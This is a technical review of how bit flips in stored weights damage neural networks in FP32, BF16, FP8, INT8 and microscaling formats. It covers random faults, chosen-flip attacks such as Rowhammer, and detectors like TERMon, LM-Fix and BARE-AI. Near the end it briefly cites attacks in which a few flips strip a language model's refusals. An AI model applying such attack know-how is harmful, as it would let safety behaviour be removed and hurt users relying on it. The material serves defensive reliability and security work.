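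Limiting the error in each weight doesn't preserve accuracy when so many weights are wrong. The INT8 classifier of Stutz and colleagues dropped from 96% to 68% accuracy at a BER of 1%, and here the BER inside the damaged piece was 7.5%. In ResNet-18, one piece is also about a third of the model. Damage at the front broke every network because the first layers have few weights and all later layers depend on their output. A 4 MB piece completely covers the first three convolutional layers of VGG-11.

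The middle of VGG-11 survived for the opposite reason. One fully connected layer takes up about 98 MB of the INT8 model, so a piece covers only 4% of it. Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed about 0.6% of that layer's weights. Some of INT8's apparent robustness therefore comes from the layer's size. But the FP32 version has the same layer, and its accuracy still fell to 0.05% even though each pulse reached only a quarter as many weights there.

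One part of their explanation seems wrong. They write that a byte of all ones sets an integer weight to its maximum value, where the scale factor limits the damage. In two's complement, 11111111 is −1 and 11111110 is −2, so the weight ends up close to zero. Networks usually tolerate near-zero weights well, which made this part of the damage unusually mild for INT8. Random flips at the same BER would probably have hurt the integer models more.

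### Computation faults in language models

The formats seem to rank in a similar order in large language models, although the best recent comparison used another type of fault. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in activations during computation. They ranked quantised integers as best able to recover, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16, but did not include FP8 and gave no accuracy figures for the ranking.

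The order makes sense if both the size and the frequency of the worst error matter. Flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a weight by the same huge factor in BF16 as in FP32, but random flips hit that bit twice as often in BF16. They hit it equally often in FP16 and BF16, but the factor is much smaller in FP16, which apparently helps FP16 more than the lower frequency helps FP32.

For FP16, Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of each bit position. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered 84.0% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without faults. When they flipped bit 14, the top exponent bit, while the model was processing the prompt, accuracy fell to 62.8%. Flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80%. The figures are noisy, since accuracy was well above 84.0% for some positions, but they are consistent with a separate measurement in which flips at random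 positions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. This is a sixteenth of the 21-point drop from bit 14, which is the loss expected if only that bit did harm.

To test a possible repair, Huang and colleagues replaced FP16 with INT8 in only one of the matrix multiplications in each block of the same model. Faults while the model was producing its first word had lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by 4.7 points, and with the change they lowered it by 1.2. The change also reduced accuracy by about one point when there were no faults.

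## Where 8-bit models still collapse

An 8-bit model rarely stores all its numbers in 8 bits. Each group of weights has a scale factor. Most units also have a bias, a constant added to the unit's sum, and language models have normalisation weights, which rescale the activations between layers. Software usually keeps these numbers in 16 or 32 bits because they take up little space and rounding them further would reduce accuracy. The bound on INT8 errors covers only the 8-bit codes, so a flip in one of these other numbers can do far more damage than a flip in an 8-bit weight.

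### Scale factors, biases and normalisation weights

A flip in a scale factor changes every weight in its group. The example group's scale factor is 0.00394, which in FP32 is 1.008 × 2^−8, with an exponent field of 119 (01110111). Flipping the sign bit negates all the weights. Flipping bit 26 multiplies them by 256, so the largest weight goes from 0.5 to 128. Flipping bit 30 multiplies them by 2^128, so even a weight with the code 1 becomes 1.3 × 10^36.

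However, the weights keep their signs and relative sizes, so the weighted sum of the inputs keeps its sign too. If the group is one output channel followed by a ReLU, the channel's output becomes enormous for inputs that gave a positive sum and stays at zero for the others. A bit-30 flip in a single FP32 weight usually affects either nearly all inputs or almost none, depending on the weight's sign.

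Random faults rarely hit bit 30 of a scale factor. In a channel of 512 INT8 weights with an FP32 scale factor, it is one of 4,128 stored bits, compared with one in every 32 bits in an FP32 model. But an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites recent work in which defences designed for weights failed to stop attacks on scale factors.

A bit flip in a bias affects one channel for every input. In integer-only inference, the chip multiplies INT8 weights by INT8 activations and adds the products in a 32-bit integer. The scale factor of that integer is the weights' scale factor times the activations' scale factor. The bias is a 32-bit integer with the same scale factor, so the chip can add it directly.

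If the activations going into and out of a layer range up to 6, their scale factor is 6/127, or 0.047, and one step of the bias is 0.00394 × 0.047, or about 0.000186. Flipping bit k moves the bias by 2^k steps. For bit 15 and above, that is more than 6, the full range of the layer's output, so 17 of the 32 possible flips push the channel to one end of its range for every image.

The sign of a bias usually determines whether a flip in one of its high bits holds the channel at its maximum or at zero. A small positive bias has zeros in bits 15 to 30, so flipping one of them increases the bias and holds the channel at its maximum. A small negative bias has ones there, so a flip decreases the bias and the ReLU outputs zero. The network then loses one channel, which is usually a mild fault. Flipping bit 31, the sign bit, has the opposite effect, sending the channel to zero if the bias was positive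 and to its maximum if it was negative.

Normalisation weights matter most in language models. A normalisation layer scales the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) to a standard size, then multiplies each activation channel by a learned weight. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in GGUF, a common format for running models locally, keep these weights in FP32. A flip in one of them rescales an activation channel for every token, and the error reaches every unit that takes that channel as input. Normalisation weights usually start training at 1, and flipping bit 30 of an FP32 number that is at least 1 but less than 2 gives infinity or NaN.

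### Why random flips seldom hit them

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of bit flips in the INT8 weights and 32-bit biases of six convolutional networks. They flipped one random bit at a time in each stored array and averaged the squared change in the class scores over 200 trials. Depending on the network, this average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias array as for the median INT8 array, which corresponds to a change in the scores about 8 to 110 times as large.

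An average of squared errors depends heavily on the few largest, so the accuracy figures are more informative. ResNet18 labelled 95.9% of its CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The median flip in a bias lowered that accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an INT8 weight did not lower it. The median bias flip also changed 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for the median weight flip.

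Capping activations made AlexNet much less vulnerable to FP32 flips, but it does not help against bias flips in INT8 models. INT8 inference already clips each layer's activations to their normal range, and a channel stuck at the top of that range is wrong but not unusually large. When Abumandour and colleagues added caps based on each layer's normal activations, bias flips ruined all six networks just as often as before.

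Random flips seldom do this damage because the biases make up so few of the stored bits. A standard ResNet18 has about 4,800 biases among its 11.2 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they account for 0.17% of the stored bits, so about one random flip in 580 hits a bias. Across the six networks, the INT8 arrays hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits. Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 bits at random across all the arrays, and the median accuracy hardly changed in five of the six networks. The smallest network, a keyword recogniser called DS-CNN, stores 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit arrays, and random flips reduced it to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs.

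Even in ResNet18, 500 random flips have a 58% chance of hitting at least one bias. A test that injects faults only into the INT8 arrays will miss failures caused by flips in the biases, and can overstate how well the whole model tolerates that many flips. Protecting the biases should add little overhead, since ResNet18's take up only about 19 kilobytes, but Abumandour and colleagues point out that most published defences cover only the weights.

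The four language models store over 99.96% of their bits in 8-bit arrays, so at most 2.5% of runs with 64 random flips should hit a bit outside those arrays. Yet as many as 12.5% of runs ended at chance accuracy. Scale factors may explain the difference. The standard 8-bit GGUF format stores a 16-bit floating-point scale factor with every 32 weights, so one bit in 272 is the top exponent bit of a scale factor. If the models used that format, 64 random flips had a 21% chance of hitting at least one such bit.

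### One exponent for 32 weights

The Open Compute Project's microscaling (MX) formats also give every block of 32 weights its own scale factor. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, lists 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit versions. The 8-bit versions store the weights, called elements, in E4M3, E5M2 or an integer format, MXINT8. The scale factor is an 8-bit number that can only be a power of two, so it acts as a shared exponent.

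*Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) gives the rule for choosing a block's shared scale. The software takes the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest weight and divides it by the largest power of two in the element format. For a block of E4M3 weights whose largest is 0.5, the scale is 2^−1 divided by 2^8, or 2^−9. The format adds a bias of 127 to the exponent and stores the result, 118, as 01110110.

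This is the same encoding as FP32's exponent field, and flipping its top bit is just as dangerous because it multiplies all 32 weights by 2^128. Of the other seven flips, one multiplies the block by 256, one doubles it, and five divide it by factors from 4 to 2^64. The all-ones code means NaN, but a single flip can reach it only from a scale factor of 1 or one of at least 2^64, and a block of small E4M3 weights has neither.

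An MX block of 32 8-bit weights takes up 264 bits, including its 8-bit shared exponent, so one random flip in 264 hits the top bit of a shared exponent. At the same bit error rate, an MX model gets 1/32 as many top-exponent-bit flips as an FP32 model with the same number of weights, because it has one such bit per block instead of one per weight. If the elements are in E4M3, a flip can also turn one of them into NaN, and this happens somewhat more often than in larger groups.

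NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores one E4M3 scale factor for each block of 16 weights. A bit flip multiplies an ordinary E4M3 scale factor by at most 256, much less than 2^128. But a flip can also turn the scale factor into NaN, which would make all 16 weights NaN.

In 2026, *Fault Analysis of Microscaling Formats on a RISC-V SoC* compared MX encodings on a small processor. The main test model was an attention classifier with two classes and only 28 weights. (Attention is the step in a language model that sets how much each token contributes to the others.) In simulation, the experiment flipped each of the model's 280 stored bits in turn and counted how often the predicted class changed. It repeated this with three other tiny models:

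| Encoding | Attention (280 flips) | Mixture-of-experts attention (280) | Anomaly detector (912) | Keyword spotter (848) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXINT8 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| MXFP8 E5M2 | 6 | 21 | 20 | 24 |
| MXFP8 E4M3 | 25 | 0 | 22 | 5 |

MXINT8 had the fewest errors overall, with 14 in 2,320 flips, against 52 for E4M3 and 71 for E5M2. Which FP8 encoding did worse depended on the model. E4M3 was by far the worst format in the main test but had no errors in another model of the same size. Electromagnetic pulses aimed at a real chip running the main model produced the same ranking as the simulation of that model, with one error for MXINT8, five for E5M2 and nine for E4M3.

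In the main test, eight of the 25 E4M3 errors came from flips that swapped the attention between two tokens, so that each position received the other token's information. A change in one element's exponent was enough to cause this. Flips in shared exponents were more harmful per bit than flips in elements, but not dramatically so:

| Encoding | Shared exponent | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| MXINT8 | 1 of 56 (1.8%) | 2 of 224 (0.9%) |
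| MXFP8 E5M2 | 2 of 56 (3.6%) | 4 of 224 (1.8%) |
| MXFP8 E4M3 | 6 of 56 (10.7%) | 19 of 224 (8.5%) |

These rates are weak evidence about large models. Rescaling a whole block preserves the proportions among its weights, so a two-class classifier may well give the same answer afterwards. The study also used blocks of four weights instead of 32, so shared exponents made up 20% of the bits instead of 3%. Its software apparently clamped NaN values too, which would prevent the failure that made E4M3 models collapse in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The best-supported result is the low error count of MXINT8, whose elements have no exponent of their own.

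### Rare critical weights in language models

Some INT8 weights are dangerous even though the error in each is bounded. The evidence comes from language models, for which the usual measure of damage is perplexity. *FuTransformer* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the mean negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a test text, given the preceding tokens, and N is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/25 would have a perplexity of 25, the same as picking at random from 25 equally likely tokens.

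Liu and Chen tested OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with a perplexity of about 25 on their test text. They stored the weights of its linear layers in INT8, with an FP32 scale factor for each output channel. They then ran 500 trials with different random seeds, flipping each bit of the INT8 codes with a probability of 3 × 10^−4 and leaving everything else intact. Most trials stayed close to the normal perplexity, but 26 (5.2%) passed 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

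The linear layers of OPT-125M have about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so at a BER of 3 × 10^−4 each trial had about 204,000 flips and changed about one weight in 420. The densest GPU Rowhammer result so far, on the RTX A5000, is about a seventh of this rate.

The same test on four other models, with 1,000 trials each, gave very different failure rates:

| Model | Flips per trial | Trials above perplexity 100 | Worst perplexity |
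|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 |

Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost the same size and received almost the same number of flips, but Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often. Number format and model size are not enough to predict how often a language model will collapse.

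Liu and Chen then searched some of the failed trials for the flips responsible. They found single flips, all in the sign bit (bit 7) of an INT8 weight, that each ruined an otherwise intact model. One raised the perplexity of OPT-125M from 25.17 to 2,480, another raised that of Llama-2-7B from 5.18 to 21,800, and a third raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.13 to 428,000. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model's perplexity was higher, which means it gave high probabilities to the wrong tokens.

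If every collapse in the random trials came from one such bit, we can estimate how rare these bits are from the failure rates. A trial flips each critical bit with probability 3 × 10^−4, and 5.2% of trials failed, so OPT-125M would have about 180 critical bits among 680 million. A random flip would have about a one in 3.8 million chance of hitting one. Qwen2.5-7B would have about 115 among 52 billion, making the chance about one in 450 million. These estimates are rough because some collapses may have needed several flips together.

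A bounded error can do this much damage because the unit multiplies it by the weight's input. Summing over many inputs protects a unit only if those inputs are of similar size, and language models often have a few activation channels with much larger values than the rest. In the layer of OPT-125M that Liu and Chen examined, one channel reached about 6, while the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

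A unit might have 768 inputs, one of them 6 and the others typically 0.1, and the same weights as before (largest 0.5, RMS 0.1). Its sum is usually about 0.66 in size. A sign-bit flip changes the sum by about 0.05 if the weight multiplies an ordinary input, but by about 3, more than four times the sum's usual size, if it multiplies the large input.

The three isolated flips fit this explanation. Each was in a weight whose input channel ranked in the top 0.3% of its layer by peak activation, and in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B the channel ranked first. But a large input is not enough to make a weight critical. In OPT-125M, the large channel feeds 3,072 weights in its layer, many more than the roughly 180 critical bits estimated for the entire model. Most of those weights must be safe to flip, and three cases are too few to show what distinguishes the critical ones.

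Better evidence comes from spreading the large activations out. Liu and Chen multiply the activations X by an orthogonal matrix Q, and the weights W by its transpose. The layer's result is unchanged, because

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

but each large activation is now shared among many channels. The large channel in Qwen2.5-7B peaks at 141, and spreading it evenly over 1,024 channels would leave 141/√1,024, or about 4.4, in each. With this change, none of the four models in the 1,000-trial tests passed a perplexity of 100. For three of them that proves little, because they had failed only once or twice before. But Qwen2.5-7B went from 34 failures to none, and its worst perplexity from 32,500 to 8.43. The extra multiplication slowed the processing of prompts by 5% to 14% in the four models they timed.

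### Error rates of a percent or more

At much higher error rates, language models fail even without rare, unlucky flips. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues tested ten INT8 language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters in *SANAI* (2026), a study of error correction for chips whose memory makes frequent errors. At BERs in the percent range, the unprotected models reached the study's perplexity ceiling of one million. The embeddings, which turn tokens into activations, and the output layer had no flips, so flips in the layers between them were enough to make the models fail.

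The expected-error formula for INT8 helps explain the difference from the trials at 3 × 10^−4. At a low BER of p, the RMS error per weight is about √(21,845 × p) steps:

| BER | RMS error in steps | Share of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^−4 | 2.6 | 2% |
| 1% | 14.8 | 12% |

If the largest weight is five times the RMS weight, the errors are about 10% of the RMS weight at the lower rate and 58% at the higher one. But *SANAI* used a single scale factor for each whole weight array in models below 7 billion parameters, so one outlier can make every quantization step in the array much larger. If the largest weight is 25 times the RMS weight, errors at a BER of 1% are nearly three times the RMS weight.

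Critical bits add to the damage. If OPT-125M really has about 180 of them, a BER of 1% would flip at least one of them in 83% of trials. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Stutz and colleagues still worked at a 1% BER, so small image classifiers are a poor guide to how low the voltage can go in memory that holds a language model.

Rahaman and colleagues report that their error correction keeps accuracy within about one percentage point of normal at bit error rates up to 12%. But they assume in their tests that errors hit only the protected layers, not the layers where they hide the check bits.

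### Chosen flips and security

Karamat and colleagues describe an attack on ResNet-18 in which 13 chosen flips cut accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. A hundred random flips had barely affected the smaller ResNet-20. Karamat and colleagues also cite an attack in which three flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 67.3% to 0%.

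A single bit flip can push an INT8 language model's accuracy below chance. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) attacked seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions and on judging whether a film review was positive. When they flipped bits only in the INT8 weights, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took three, five and seven flips. When they also allowed flips in the biases and normalisation weights, which the models kept in 16-bit floating point, one flip was enough every time.

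These are best cases for an attacker, since Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs and measured accuracy on only 100 questions. But they made the attack harder by allowing only flips that left the weight within its layer's normal range. The same restriction applied when they attacked the models in BF16, and there too one flip was always enough. An attacker can therefore ruin a floating-point model without creating a huge weight, and limiting the size of errors, as INT8 does, offers little protection against chosen flips.

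Some attacks make a model much less accurate but leave its writing fluent. In *SilentStriker* (2025), 50 bit flips reduced the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an INT8 model with 32 billion parameters, to below 10% on several tests, yet its text read almost as naturally as before. Users might assume that such a model is just weak and not realize it has been damaged.

Random flips are less likely to hit a critical bit when few of the stored bits are critical, but an attacker needs to find and flip only one. Qwen2.5-7B stayed below a perplexity of 100 in 966 of 1,000 trials with 15.7 million random flips each, yet one particular flip raised its perplexity to 428,000. INT8 has a much smaller share of critical bits than FP32, which makes accidents less dangerous but doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting those that remain.

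Attackers may not need to hit an exact bit. Abumandour and colleagues confined random flips to the small high-precision arrays. Each of the six convolutional networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and each of the four language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5%. Abumandour and colleagues also used real Rowhammer flips on a desktop computer to bring the median accuracy of all four language models down to 25%, chance level for questions with four options.

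Storing the weights in fewer bits does not solve this problem. Abumandour and colleagues cite a result in which one-bit weights raised the average number of chosen flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But the biases and normalisation weights usually stay at high precision, however few bits the other weights use. When the group repeated its test on Llama-3.2-3B with mostly 6-bit and then mostly 4-bit weights, the model fell to chance accuracy in 96% of runs at each precision.

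## What harmful corruptions look like in each format, and which checks catch them

The number format affects both how likely a harmful corruption is and how easy it is to find. In an FP32 model, a harmful random flip usually leaves a weight far outside the normal range. In an E4M3 model, it usually leaves a NaN code. In an INT8 model, it leaves a value that an intact weight could have had.

### What a scan of the stored weights can find

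Bit 30 is 0 in nearly all trained FP32 weights, so a program can find most harmful flips by looking for a 1 there. To catch harmful flips in lower exponent bits, which can leave a weight below 2, it must compare each weight with the largest clean weight in that layer. About half of the huge weights it finds will be negative and mostly harmless.

The scan is even simpler for E4M3 with absmax scaling, because any NaN code in the stored weights means corruption. This scan would have found the damage in all five FP8 models that collapsed in the CIFAR-10 experiment. It misses flips that leave a weight finite, but those rarely do harm.

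INT8 offers almost nothing to look for, because nearly every code that a flip can produce also occurs in intact weights.

Under absmax scaling, −128 is the only INT8 code that an intact weight never has, so finding it in the stored weights means they have changed.

A single flip can produce −128 (10000000 in binary) only from 0, −64, −96, −112, −120, −124, −126 or −127. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest lies 4.9 standard deviations from zero, about 1.6% of them have one of these codes, nearly all of them 0. Only one of the eight bits in such a weight gives −128 when flipped, so about one random flip in 500 produces it. After 500 flips, a scan has a 64% chance of finding at least one −128. But it would miss nearly all the single sign-bit flips that ruin a language model, because flipping the sign bit (bit 7) produces −128 only when the weight's code is 0, and about 98% of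 sign-bit flips hit a weight with another code.

Pruning makes the scan for −128 much more useful. If half the weights are zero and still in memory, one random flip in 16 turns a zero into −128. Each of these flips moves only one weight to the edge of its range, but finding the −128 shows that the memory is faulty.

Some software uses the spare code, −128, for other purposes. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) protects data for language models by hiding check bits inside it. In INT8 activations, it uses −128 as a second zero, so the choice between the two zeros carries one bit. A scan for −128 has to skip such data.

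These scans don't cover scale factors, biases or normalisation weights. A flip in a scale factor doesn't change any INT8 code. These values need their own range check or a second copy, which adds little overhead because there are so few of them.

### Checking the bits or checking the behaviour

An integrity check compares the stored bits with a summary that the software made while they were intact. The simplest summary is a checksum, the sum of all the codes in a group. Flipping bit k of an INT8 code changes the sum by 2^k, so a checksum always detects a single flip. It can miss two flips at the same bit position in different codes if one turns a 0 into a 1 and the other turns a 1 into a 0. Hashes make such misses extremely unlikely, and error-correcting codes store enough extra information to repair the damage.

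An integrity check works almost equally well in any format, so it is the most dependable option for INT8. The hardware checker in *SANAI* tests weights on their way from memory to the arithmetic units and, according to Rahaman and colleagues, detects every single-bit flip. In their synthesised design, it adds 0.41% to the chip area and causes no delay. It stores its check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive weights, whereas a conventional checker would need another 1.22 MB for ResNet-18, about a tenth of the model's size.

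Many systems verify a model only when they load it. Qi and colleagues point out that this misses later changes to the weights, which the accelerator keeps reading from memory. *SILK* therefore checks the weights during inference. It divides them into units of 256 bytes (512 for INT8) and adjusts some of their lowest bits so that each unit carries a 36-bit check. The check depends on a secret key, because an attacker who could rewrite the weights could also recompute an ordinary checksum. A 128-bit tag covers each group of 32 units, and the chip releases no result until the tag has passed. In tests on INT4 models, altering the low bits raised mean perplexity by less than 0.4%. Reading all the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model took 0.41% longer.

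Integrity checks also report harmless changes. Of the 36 corrupted FP32 and FP8 models in the CIFAR-10 experiment, 21 had lost practically no accuracy, but a complete integrity check would have reported all 36. Sateesan and Dushku argue that this is a poor fit for satellites and remote sensors, where stopping the model or sending a new copy is expensive. Security features can add to the problem. *SILK*, for example, disables a key after 64 failed checks to stop attackers from guessing. ECC-corrected errors don't count towards the limit, but an uncorrected flip would fail the check at every read, so one harmless fault could eventually lock the device if nobody repairs it.

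A behavioural monitor avoids these alarms by checking the model's activations and outputs instead of its bits. It also detects some problems unrelated to the weights, such as a failing camera.

There are good reasons to report every change, though. Harmless flips may be the first sign of an attack or of failing memory. Some attacks also aim to keep the model's behaviour looking normal, as *SilentStriker* did with fluent but inaccurate text. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which 5 to 25 flips make a language model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A monitor that sees only ordinary requests might miss these attacks. *LM-Fix* therefore treats every flip as a possible attack, whatever caused it.

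How often to check depends on how fast an attacker can flip bits. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that less frequent checks may be enough, because *GPUHammer* needed about 30 hours per memory bank to cause one useful flip. That was reasonable in 2025, but *GPUThor* has since produced over a hundred times as many flips per gigabyte on the same card.

Faster repairs also weaken the argument for ignoring harmless flips, because an unnecessary repair wastes little time. *LM-Fix* stores extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, which lets it locate up to 50 damaged weights in a layer and recalculate their exact values. This was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The argument is stronger for a satellite that can only repair its model by downloading a fresh copy over a slow link.

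### How TERMon decides

TERMon, the behavioural monitor that Sateesan and Dushku built, takes eight measurements during each inference:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input image
- the mean activation and the share of zeros after the first convolutional layer
- the largest activation after the first fully connected layer
- the highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread

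The normal range for each measurement comes from running the intact classifier on 50,000 training images, grouped by predicted class. Within each class, the range excludes the lowest 0.0625% and the highest 0.0625% of values. Across both ends of eight measurements, these exclusions add up to 1%, the intended false alarm rate. Each class has about 5,000 images, so only about three lie beyond each limit.

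When the deployed model labels an image "cat", TERMon compares the eight measurements with the ranges for cats and flags the inference if any of them falls outside. On a small programmable chip, the comparison takes two clock cycles and uses about 7% of the logic. These figures exclude computing the measurements, which the prototype did on an ordinary processor.

Requiring every measurement to lie inside a range also deals with NaN. A program that asks "is this above the limit?" gets the answer no for NaN and lets it pass, but NaN doesn't lie inside any range either. (The chip receives the measurements as 16-bit integers, which cannot be NaN, so there the result depends on the conversion.)

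The flag rates separate harmful and benign corruptions completely:

| Models | Number tested | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, intact | 1 | 1.03% |
| FP32, benign corruption | 8 | 1.0% to 1.1% |
| FP32, harmful corruption | 10 | 66.5% to 100%, mean 88.1% |
| FP8, intact | 1 | 0.93% |
| FP8, benign corruption | 13 | 0.9% to 1.0% |
| FP8, harmful corruption | 5 | 100% |

The harmful models here are those that lost at least 49.6 percentage points of accuracy. All the flag rates below 100% come from FP32 sequence A, where the model still labelled some images correctly. If the damaged model were as accurate as the intact one on the unflagged images and only guessed on the flagged ones, its accuracy after 50 flips would be about 35%, close to the measured 34.4%. TERMon therefore probably missed few of the inferences that the fault had corrupted, and its mean flag rate of 88.1% understates its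 sensitivity.

Separate ranges for each class were unnecessary for weight faults. A single set of ranges for all classes gave the same mean flag rate of 88.1% on harmful models, and 0.96% on the intact one.

The position of the limits mattered much more. An earlier version rounded them outwards to an evenly spaced grid, which cut the flag rate for one harmful model from 66.6% to 2.0%.

Detection also depends on where the measurements are taken. A more elaborate statistical test, using the same eight measurements, flagged 66.4% of inferences under heavy faults, almost the same as TERMon. When it used the 128 channel averages from the last convolutional layer instead, it flagged only 1.3%, which is close to the false-alarm rate. Sateesan and Dushku suggest that many barely affected measurements masked the few useful ones. But the faults may not have affected the averages at all. Most of this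 network's weights are in the fully connected layers, which come after the point of measurement, so a huge weight there could not have changed the averages.

The experiment gives no evidence about INT8, and TERMon may not do as well there. INT8 inference clips activations to their normal range, so the largest activation can't reveal a fault, and TERMon has trouble detecting abnormal behaviour that stays within normal limits. For example, when the classifier, which was trained on animals and vehicles, received photographs of house numbers, TERMon flagged only 13.6% of them.

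### Detectors that aim at every flip

*LM-Fix* checks for faults by running the model on a fixed text. After the model answers a prompt, but before the software delivers the answer, the software feeds the model this text, has it generate one token and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. Any difference counts as a fault. The stored copy takes up less than a kilobyte.

Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 single random flips into each of ten language models. The table shows how many they detected with fixed texts of different lengths, and how much the 200-token text slowed the model down when it answered with up to 200 tokens:

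| Format | Models | 1 token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Slowdown at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 | 46–48% | 94–97% | 98–99% | 4.7–7.7% |
| FP16 | 3 | 24–36% | 91–95% | 98–99% | 1.0–2.4% |
| BF16 | 2 | 14–19% | 91–94% | 97–98% | 3.4–4.0% |
| FP8 | 2 | 8–10% | 96–97% | 98–99% | 2.2–2.8% |
| INT8 | 1 | 35% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |

A flip goes undetected when its effect is so small that rounding removes it before the last layer. A longer text gives the effect more chances to reach that layer. The smallest INT8 flip moves a weight by one step, or 0.8% of the group's largest weight, while the smallest FP32 flip changes a weight by about one part in eight million. This may be why INT8 had the highest detection rate, although one model is weak evidence. The undetected flips were mostly in the lowest bits and left perplexity practically unchanged. The method also detected all the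 refusal-removing attacks in tests on an FP8 model.

The comparison has to be exact, so the hardware must produce identical results every time. If a different driver or batch size changes the order of additions, the last digits can change and cause a false alarm in an intact model.

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, try to detect small faults from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. They measure statistics of each layer's activations, such as the share of zeros and the entropy, and train a classifier to distinguish intact models from corrupted ones. In 200 trials per setting on two image classifiers, they report these results for random flips:

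| Random flips | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 97.4% | 2.9% |

These figures are surprisingly high. The paper does not give the number format for this test, but if it was FP32, more than half of all random flips would change one weight among millions by less than 1%. The figures also seem too high given the paper's own results by bit position, where detection accuracy was 95% to 98% for exponent flips, 90% to 93% for sign flips and 70% to 75% for mantissa flips. Since 23 of FP32's 32 bits are mantissa bits, detection accuracy for a single random flip should be about 79%, not 91.3%. Accuracy with 1,000 random flips in ResNet-18 was 93.2%, lower than the average for eight flips in the two classifiers, although more damage should be easier to detect. The results need independent confirmation before anyone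 relies on them for small faults.

The *BARE-AI* tests with chosen flips are more informative because they include INT8. The attacks cut the accuracy of three INT8 image classifiers to between 23% and 33%, and the monitor detected the attacks with 95% to 97% accuracy, slightly less than in FP32. A harmful INT8 corruption can therefore be visible in the activations even when every stored weight looks normal. Detection accuracy was lower, at 81% and 83%, for two INT8 language models that judged film reviews. Rahaman and colleagues did not test FP8. They estimate that the monitor adds about 10% to inference time, or about 6% if it takes fewer measurements.

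### What a bfloat16 checksum misses

A checksum can test a calculation as well as stored data. To check a matrix product C = AB, the program adds up each row of C, then computes the same sums with less work by multiplying A by the row sums of B. The two results would match in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them differ slightly, so the check needs a threshold for the difference. The textbook formula for that threshold doesn't work at the low precision of BF16 (also called bfloat16).

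Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and chose a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the finished product. With a single flip, the check caught:

| Flipped bit in the BF16 number | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sign | 156 of 200 (78%) |
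| Upper four exponent bits | 166 of 200 (83%) |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

Flipping two or four of the lowest mantissa bits made no difference, so the check missed all 600 cases. It caught 76% of exponent flips, below the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data.

The missed mantissa flips probably don't matter for accuracy. In Khosla's spot checks, flips in the lower three mantissa bits changed a number by 0.4% to 3%, and flips in the upper four changed it by 3% to 49%. Most of the models that Mubarik and colleagues tested in FP32 tolerated far more mantissa flips than were missed here.

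None of the exponent flips that the check missed caused an enormous error. The missed flips either shrank a number or made a small one moderately larger. Khosla's matrices held random values between −1 and 1, so a typical element of the product is about 21 in size, and his threshold corresponds to a change of about 13 in a row's sum.

The misses matter more to someone who wants to detect failing hardware. Khosla cites an earlier study of 15 faulty production machines in which a similar check, run in FP32, found errors on only one.

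Khosla's first analysis counted a fault only if the difference exceeded the threshold, which understated detection of upper exponent flips by up to 14 percentage points. He attributes this to infinite differences, but infinity exceeds any threshold, so the missed values were presumably NaN. The corrected program counts every non-finite difference as a fault. A range check on an FP8 model also needs to flag non-finite values explicitly, since NaN is the corruption it has to catch.

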